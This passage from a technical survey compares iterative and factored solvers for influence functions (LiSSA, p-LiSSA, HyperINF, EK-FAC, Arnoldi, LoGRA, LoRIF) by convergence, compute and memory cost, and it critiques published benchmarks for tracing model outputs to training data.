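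Fisher and colleagues argue that these gains are marginal. The training set is itself a sample, so a score computed from it differs from the score that unlimited data would give. Bringing that difference below ε requires n to grow in proportion to 1/ε, and since SVRG makes full passes over the data, its compute then grows like LiSSA's. By this argument, SVRG is faster only by a constant factor, when sampling noise is large. The argument is sound if the goal is to estimate a property of the population. But tracing a model's output to its training data concerns that particular dataset, so the counts in the table are the relevant ones.

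A more practical objection to SVRG is that each snapshot requires a full pass over the data. On ImageNet, one pass takes 85 times as many Hessian-vector products as the whole LiSSA run that Klochkov and Liu recommend for ResNet-18. SVRG makes sense when the dataset is small or when the scores must be accurate to several digits.

The analysis assumes a convex loss with a unique minimiser, a positive smallest eigenvalue and a limit on the curvature of any one example. The counts in the table concern only the quadratic q, so they should also apply to damped G, whose samples never have negative curvature, but they don't apply to the exact Hessian of a neural network. Fisher and colleagues found that H had negative eigenvalues when they fine-tuned two transformers, BART-base and DistilGPT-2. They chose the smallest λ that kept q from falling without limit along the SGD iterates. That check is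 weak because q can take hundreds of steps to fall noticeably along a direction of slight negative curvature.

### p-LiSSA

Another way to deal with negative curvature is to change the system. Lyu, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates*, propose pseudo-LiSSA, or p-LiSSA, which iterates

u ← u − ηH(Hu − g).

This is gradient descent on the squared length of Hu − g, the alternative that Pearlmutter mentioned. The matrix H² has no negative eigenvalues, so the iteration converges without damping whenever H is invertible and η is small enough. Each step takes two HVPs, which must come from independent batches. If a batch estimates a curvature as 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, the square of one estimate averages 0.0125, while the product of two independent estimates averages the correct 0.01.

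The drawback is again the squared condition number. In the original example, reaching 1% error takes about 46,000 steps with η set to one over the largest eigenvalue of H², while LiSSA takes 458.

Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by solving for only about 10% of the parameters and keeping the rest fixed. They choose parameters that are relevant to the data in question, and they choose them to avoid low curvature. The iteration becomes u ← u − ηH_Jᵀ(H_J u − g), where H_J contains the columns of H for the chosen parameters, and it converges to a least-squares fit.

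They report an average relative residual of 0.039, against 0.379 for conjugate gradient, the best competitor. At their largest scale, 20 million parameters, p-LiSSA on 10% of the parameters reached 0.052, compared with 0.777 for LiSSA. These figures don't measure the same thing, because the residual divides the length of Hu − g by the length of g for the other solvers, but uses H_Jᵀ(H_J u − g) in place of Hu − g for p-LiSSA on 10% of the parameters.

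The three-parameter example shows that a small restricted residual doesn't imply a good solution to the full system. If only the third parameter may change, u = 0 has an ordinary relative residual of 1 but a restricted residual of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. If only the first parameter may change, u = 0.1 gives a restricted residual of exactly zero, but 82% of g remains unexplained in the full system. So the ninefold improvement isn't evidence that p-LiSSA solves the influence equation better than LiSSA.

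The evidence is better for Lyu and colleagues' intended use, editing a model to forget a class of data. On a news-classification task, their edited BERT model had 65.45% accuracy on the remaining classes, compared with 60.06% for a full-parameter influence update and 65.52% for retraining without the class. The edited model and the full-parameter update differ in both the solver and the set of parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the solver caused the improvement.

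The advice to avoid low curvature concerns weight edits, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that flat directions account for much of the LDS, which evaluates attribution scores. An edit moves the weights by the full solution, so a huge step along a flat direction can leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds. A score uses the solution only in a dot product, and damping with G caps the weight of any direction at 1/λ.

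### HyperINF

LiSSA doesn't build the inverse, but for a small enough matrix one can iterate on the inverse itself. Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, use Schulz's method, which improves an approximate inverse X of A by repeating

X ← X(2I − AX).

Each iteration squares the error matrix I − AX. Starting from X = ηI, t iterations give the first 2ᵗ terms of LiSSA's series. In the example with η = 0.1, nine iterations give the same result as 512 LiSSA steps, and the third coordinate is then within 1% of its exact value.

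Each iteration of Schulz's method multiplies full matrices, which is impractical for a p × p Hessian. HyperINF therefore works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small d × r matrices added to its layers. The flattened gradient of one such matrix has rd entries, so its curvature block would be rd × rd. HyperINF replaces this block with a d × d matrix, the average of VVᵀ, where V is the gradient in its d × r shape. At r = 16, the smaller matrix takes 0.39% of the memory of the full block. The replacement is exact in expectation only if the columns of V are independent, identically distributed and zero on average. Schulz's method inverts the smaller matrix very accurately, but the error from the replacement remains.

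Part of the evidence against LiSSA comes from a synthetic test by Zhou and colleagues. They drew N random vectors of dimension d with standard normal entries, averaged their outer products, added damping of 0.01, and compared each method's answer with the exact one. Schulz's method converged in every case. LiSSA converged only when N was large, and its error exploded in most cases.

The LiSSA iteration in the paper has no scaling factor, which alone would explain the result. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is close to (1 + √(d/N))², and the unscaled series diverges once an eigenvalue exceeds 2, which happens when d is more than about 17% of N. With d = 512 and N = 200, the largest eigenvalue is about 6.8. Schulz's method started from 0.0005 times the identity, which plays the same role as a scaling factor of 0.0005. With a scaling factor of η = 1/6.8, full-batch LiSSA would converge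 on that matrix in about 3,100 steps.

Their complexity comparison also counts a matrix with r²d² entries in LiSSA's memory use, but LiSSA with HVPs stores only a few vectors of length rd.

On real models, HyperINF clearly outperformed LiSSA as run in the HyperINF paper. The paper flipped 20% of the labels in six language tasks, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each, and inspected the 20% of the data that each method ranked as most suspicious. On average, HyperINF found 57.7% of the flipped labels, a plain gradient dot product found 49.5%, and LiSSA found 36.4%. A short LiSSA run stays close to the dot product because it starts there, so LiSSA's much worse result points to bad settings or divergence, not just to stopping early.

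Gains were smaller when Zhou and colleagues used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama2-7B. With 20% of the data, accuracy averaged over four reasoning tasks was 48.1% for HyperINF, 46.9% for LiSSA and 46.1% for random selection. Comparing HyperINF with a scaled LiSSA run on the same d × d matrix would show how much of the gain comes from Schulz's method rather than from using a solver that converges.

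## Cost per query and the limit on model size

Tracing an output to its training data takes two steps. The solve computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product u, and the scan takes the dot product of u with the gradient of every training example. Each query needs its own solve, but one scan can handle any number of queries if their solves finish before it starts. A faster solver does not speed up the scan, which takes about as much computation as an epoch of training.

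### Solve and scan

A convenient unit is one pass, meaning one sequence going forwards or backwards through the model. With the finite-difference product of Klochkov and Liu, a LiSSA step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, so T steps on one sequence each take 4T passes. A training gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, so a scan of n sequences takes 2n. For Q queries, the solves take more passes than the scan when 4TQ > 2n, or

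Q > n/(2T).

With a million training sequences and 2,000 steps per solve, the solves take more compute than the scan of the training data once there are more than 250 queries. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, but accounting for this raises the threshold only to 300 queries.

Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, tested a BERT classifier with 14.7 million trainable parameters and about 390,000 training examples. Finding the most influential examples for one query took more than two hours on a V100 GPU. They shortened this in three ways. They compute gradients only for the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the query's, which they find with a nearest-neighbour search. The solver uses single-example batches and 1,000 to 2,000 steps, with up to four repeats to reduce noise. The repeats run in parallel on separate GPUs.

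| Training examples scored | Original solve, 1 GPU | Faster solve, 1 GPU | Faster solve, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 390,000 | over 2 hours | – | – |
| 10,000 | 14.7 min | 6.6 min | 2.4 min |
| 1,000 | 10.9 min | 3.1 min | 1.5 min |

On one GPU, scoring 9,000 more examples adds 3.5 to 3.8 minutes, so a full scan would take about two and a half hours. Subtracting the time to scan 1,000 examples leaves about 10.5 minutes for the original solve and 2.7 for the faster one. If Guo and colleagues had kept the full scan, the faster solve would have saved only about 5% of the total time. Their headline speed-up of 82 times compares four GPUs with one, and on a single GPU the speed-up is 38 times.

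Most of the gain therefore comes from skipping training examples, and the search misses many influential ones. With 50,000 neighbours it found close to 60% of the most influential examples, and with 5,000 it found about 20%. The fastest runs used 1,000, so they can't have found more than about 20%. Guo and colleagues report correlations above 95% between the fast and full scores, but these cover only the examples that both methods scored. Their retraining test is more reassuring, because removing the examples that the fast method chose changed the loss about as much as removing those that the full method chose. The missed examples may therefore have close substitutes.

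The solver's error was measured against the configuration of the same solver that used the most compute. This comparison would miss any error that all the configurations share, such as incomplete convergence in low-curvature directions.

### Memory

LiSSA stores four vectors the size of the model: the weights, g, the current u and the latest product. For 7 billion parameters at four bytes each, these take up 112 GB. CG stores one more vector, and a finite-difference product may need a temporary copy of the weights. Training the same model with Adam, the standard optimiser, also takes four such vectors: the weights, the gradient and two running averages. LiSSA therefore needs roughly as much memory as training all of a model's weights, so memory alone does not limit it to smaller models than training does. Klochkov and Liu report that their code runs LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models with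 four A100 GPUs.

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022) saw memory as the main obstacle for models with hundreds of millions of parameters. They wrote that vectors of this size left room for only one training example per Hessian-vector product, which made each product less accurate. Klochkov and Liu's batch sizes suggest that a language model can tolerate one-example batches, because a single sequence contains hundreds of tokens.

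### What queries can share

Queries on the same model can share η and the batch size, since neither depends on g.

If all the queries use the same random batch at each step, they can share the forward pass at the unperturbed weights. The other three passes depend on each query's u, so a step for Q queries takes 3Q + 1 passes instead of 4Q. This saves at most a quarter of the passes, and the program still has to hold a separate g and u for every query, which takes 56 GB per query at 7 billion parameters. Each solution is still unbiased, but the noise in different solutions is no longer independent.

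Analyzing queries in aggregate saves the most computation. The solution is linear in g, so the solution for a sum of query gradients is the sum of their solutions. Finding which training examples raised the average loss on 10,000 validation examples therefore takes one solve, with the average gradient as g, whereas ranking the training examples separately for each validation example takes 10,000 solves.

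Sharing one scan of the training gradients among many queries takes extra memory, because every query's solution must be available throughout the scan. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 solutions take 28 TB. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which uses EK-FAC, stores the part of each solution for each weight matrix as a rank-32 approximation. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes 64 times less space.

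### The bill for Mistral 7B

For Mistral 7B, Klochkov and Liu recommend 2,000 steps at λ = 5. At four passes per step, the solve for one query takes 8,000 passes, as many as computing the gradients of 4,000 training sequences. This is negligible next to scanning 10 million sequences, which takes 20 million passes. Solves for a thousand queries take 8 million passes, or about 6 million if the queries share batches.

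Smaller damping λ changes this quickly, since T = 2/(λη) and η can hardly be raised to compensate. The table keeps η at the published 0.0002. The last column gives the number of queries at which the solves take as many passes as scanning 10 million sequences.

| λ | Steps | Passes, one query | Passes, 1,000 queries | Queries that match the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8 million | 2,500 |
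| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40 million | 500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400 million | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 4 million | 4 billion | 5 |

If a pass takes a tenth of a second, for example, one query takes about 13 minutes at λ = 5, 11 hours at λ = 0.1 and nearly five days at λ = 0.01. A thousand queries at λ = 5 would take about nine days.

These step counts depend on curvature more than on the number of parameters. Llama-1 and Mistral both have 7 billion parameters, but Llama-1's largest eigenvalue is less than a third of Mistral's, and Klochkov and Liu recommend half as many steps for it. They checked their settings against PBRF only on the two ResNets, so the 2,000 steps for Mistral are a prediction from theory. The safer η of 0.00017 would add about 18% to every count in the table.

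### Factoring the curvature once

EK-FAC prepares its factors once and reuses them for every query, so the number of steps and the damping drop out of the cost.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared LiSSA, EK-FAC and the plain dot product by their correlation with PBRF on small academic datasets and a medium-sized language model. LiSSA and EK-FAC both beat the dot product. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at computing influence for several queries, because LiSSA had to run again for each one. For the language model, the PBRF reference was approximated with a long run of Adam.

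EK-FAC needs more storage than LiSSA. Bao and colleagues calculate that, in the GPT-NeoX architecture, the factors take 3 times the space of an attention weight matrix and 5.25 times that of a feed-forward weight matrix. By those ratios, the factors for a 7-billion-parameter model would need between 84 and 147 GB. They can stay on disk between queries, but a solver's vectors have to be in memory while it runs.

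Bao and colleagues' comparison of LiSSA with CG, described earlier, also covered EK-FAC and other methods. The times below are for one A800 GPU, with 500 training examples per query.

| Method | Preparation | Time per query | Rank correlation with CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG (the reference) | none | 15 min | – |
| LiSSA | none | 75 min | 0.52 |
| EK-FAC | 70 min | 3.6 s | 0.61 |
| Gradient dot product | none | 5.8 s | 0.22 |
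| Arnoldi iteration | 3.4 hours | 3.9 min | 0.07 |

EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA from the first query and less than CG from the fifth. Its correlation is higher than LiSSA's by about one standard deviation across the ten queries, so the main reason to use EK-FAC here is speed.

The settings explain much of LiSSA's result. Bao and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 and at most T = 10,000 steps. In the flattest directions, this recovers about 0.1% of the solution, because ηλT is 0.001. Stopping after 10,000 steps adds implicit damping of about 0.1, a thousand times λ. The step rule requires 20 million steps, which would take 104 days per query at the measured 0.45 seconds per step. LiSSA is impractical at this damping for any η, since even η = 0.1, if the model allowed it, would require 200,000 steps, or 25 hours.

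The CG solution used as the reference has problems too. Bao and colleagues describe their CG as a mini-batch variation, and their longest run was 2,000 iterations with batches of 32 sequences. It took 15 minutes, or 0.46 seconds per iteration, the same as LiSSA, which is consistent with that batch size. If CG drew a new batch at each iteration, it lost the properties that make it converge, and if it used one batch throughout, it solved the system for those 32 sequences instead of the training set. The correlations with this reference, 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.61 for EK-FAC, are therefore weak evidence about either method's error.

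Once the solve takes only seconds, scoring the training samples takes up most of the query time. *Usable XAI* (2024) reports that EK-FAC on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 needed about three minutes to score 500 training samples for one query on eight A100s, after a preparation stage that can take hours. At that rate, about 0.36 seconds per sample, scoring a million samples would take about 100 hours, with almost none of that time spent on the inverse.

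### Keeping only the steepest directions

The Arnoldi method of Schioppa and colleagues also does its curvature computation once. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H, each time removing the components along the vectors it already has. After 200 products it has an orthonormal basis for a 200-dimensional subspace, and H restricted to that subspace is a small matrix that is easy to diagonalise. The method keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, usually 10 to 100 of them. Scoring an example then takes one Jacobian-vector product per kept eigenvector, without storing a full gradient.

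They report that this is three to four orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA at finding mislabelled images by their self-influence. They measured this on a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST with 20% of the labels randomised.

| Method | Scoring time | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 4,900 s | 95.0% |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 0.2 s | 84.0% |
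| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9 s | 92.9% |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions, no Hessian | 1.9 s | 93.9% |

Arnoldi's times leave out 353 seconds of preparation. Including that time, Arnoldi is 14 times faster than LiSSA on this task. Self-influence is the worst case for LiSSA, because every image is its own query and needs its own solve. To trace a single test output, LiSSA would have needed one solve of ten steps, far less work than Arnoldi's 200 products.

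The accuracy figures are weak evidence about the inverse either way, since a random projection without a Hessian did as well as Arnoldi. Curvature mattered more on translation. When Schioppa and colleagues shuffled the translations of 256 sentences in a sample of 4,096, Arnoldi with 20 directions reached an average precision of 54%, compared with 28% for the random projection. They didn't run LiSSA in this test.

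Preparation time grew linearly with model size, reaching 15 hours on a four-core TPUv2 for a vision transformer with 300 million parameters. The method also needs far more storage than LiSSA while it builds the basis. At four bytes per number, 200 basis vectors take 240 GB for that transformer and 5.6 TB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

In the comparison by Bao and colleagues, Arnoldi kept 20 directions and had a correlation of 0.07, plausibly because it dropped the flat directions. The plain dot product did better because it keeps those directions, even though it weights them wrongly.

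### Projecting the gradients

Projection methods prepare both the solve and the scan in advance. They scan the training set once and store a compressed gradient for each example, because 10 million full gradients at 28 GB each would take 280 petabytes. LoGRA (2024) compresses the gradient of each weight matrix by multiplying it on each side by a random matrix, then inverts a damped matrix built from the compressed gradients. That matrix is small enough to store, so a new query needs only one gradient computation, a matrix multiplication and a read through the stored gradients.

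In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) explain that using more dimensions per layer gives better scores, but the stored gradients grow in proportion to the number of dimensions and the curvature matrix grows with its square. This limits LoGRA to around 100,000 dimensions per layer. LoRIF stores each compressed gradient as a product of two thin matrices. It also keeps only the leading directions of the curvature, but gives the rest a weight of 1/λ, whereas Arnoldi drops them. If it kept no leading directions, its score would reduce to a dot product.

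Accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on GPT-2 small, with 233,000 training examples. The times cover a batch of 487 queries and exclude the initial scan.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest setting | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA, largest setting | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF, medium setting | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
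| LoGRA, smallest setting | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 s |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

LoRIF's largest setting has an LDS 13% lower than EK-FAC's and answers the batch of queries 250 times faster. The smaller settings reach half of EK-FAC's LDS or less. EK-FAC takes 20 hours, mostly to recompute training gradients that LoRIF stores. Someone with only 487 queries to run could reasonably prefer EK-FAC.

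The largest test used the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Li and colleagues answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes from 1.3 TiB of stored gradients. Retraining is infeasible at that size, so they evaluated the results with a tail-patch score, which measures how much one more training step on the retrieved examples raises the probability of the query's answer. LoRIF's score was 2.2 times LoGRA's. The comparisons at 7 and 70 billion parameters include neither EK-FAC nor an iterative solver, so it is unknown how much accuracy projection loses at those sizes.

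### What people use now

Li and colleagues compare LoRIF with LoGRA, the similar method TrackStar, gradient dot products, EK-FAC and representation similarity, but not with any iterative solver. They list LiSSA among the early approximations and say that projection methods avoid slower iterative solvers. One paper is limited evidence that the field has moved away from these solvers, but the available software is consistent with such a shift. Kronfluence, the official implementation of the EK-FAC work on language models, is built around Kronecker factors. Bao and colleagues date its release to July 2024. CG and the Neumann series remain available in curvlinops as general tools for curvature matrices.

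Iterative solvers are still used in narrower roles. Yang and colleagues used LiSSA as a baseline on image classifiers in March 2026. ASTRA uses the iteration to refine EK-FAC's estimate in a few hundred steps. Klochkov and Liu propose LiSSA as a baseline for checking lighter methods, because it makes no assumption about the structure of G, but they don't necessarily recommend it as the method of choice.

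### When LiSSA is impractical

The claim that LiSSA is impractical is usually about large models, but damping and the number of queries matter at least as much.

Iterative solvers are practical for a few queries at heavy damping, even at 7 billion parameters. Twenty queries on Mistral at λ = 5 take 160,000 passes, fewer than a scan of 100,000 sequences requires. For thousands of separate queries, they are too slow at almost any model size compared with EK-FAC or a projection, which prepare once for all the queries. Bao and colleagues' timings put the break-even point at five queries or fewer on a small transformer, but they used damping so light that LiSSA could not compete.

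At light damping, LiSSA needs too many steps to be practical for even one query on a model as small as ResNet-18, as shown earlier. Mistral at λ = 0.1 is an intermediate case, where each query takes half a day and running a few is feasible.

It is unclear whether LiSSA is practical at the damping values people want. Klochkov and Liu separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences at λ = 5. Bao and colleagues tested whether influence scores could find the sentences that state a given fact, using a model with 560 million parameters. The scores beat every baseline at λ = 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, but at 10⁻⁴ they were close to a plain dot product. At λ = 10⁻⁶, LiSSA with η = 0.001 would need two billion steps. Values of λ from different papers aren't strictly comparable, because the size of G depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens, but that can't explain a difference of a factor of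 more than a million.

At 7 billion parameters, LiSSA may therefore be most useful as a reference for checking faster methods, as Klochkov and Liu propose. Running it on 20 queries at λ = 5 and scoring a few thousand training examples with full gradients would take a few hours at a tenth of a second per pass. Comparing the scores with those from EK-FAC and LoRIF at the same damping would give the first direct measure of how much accuracy those methods lose at this scale, though only for heavy damping.
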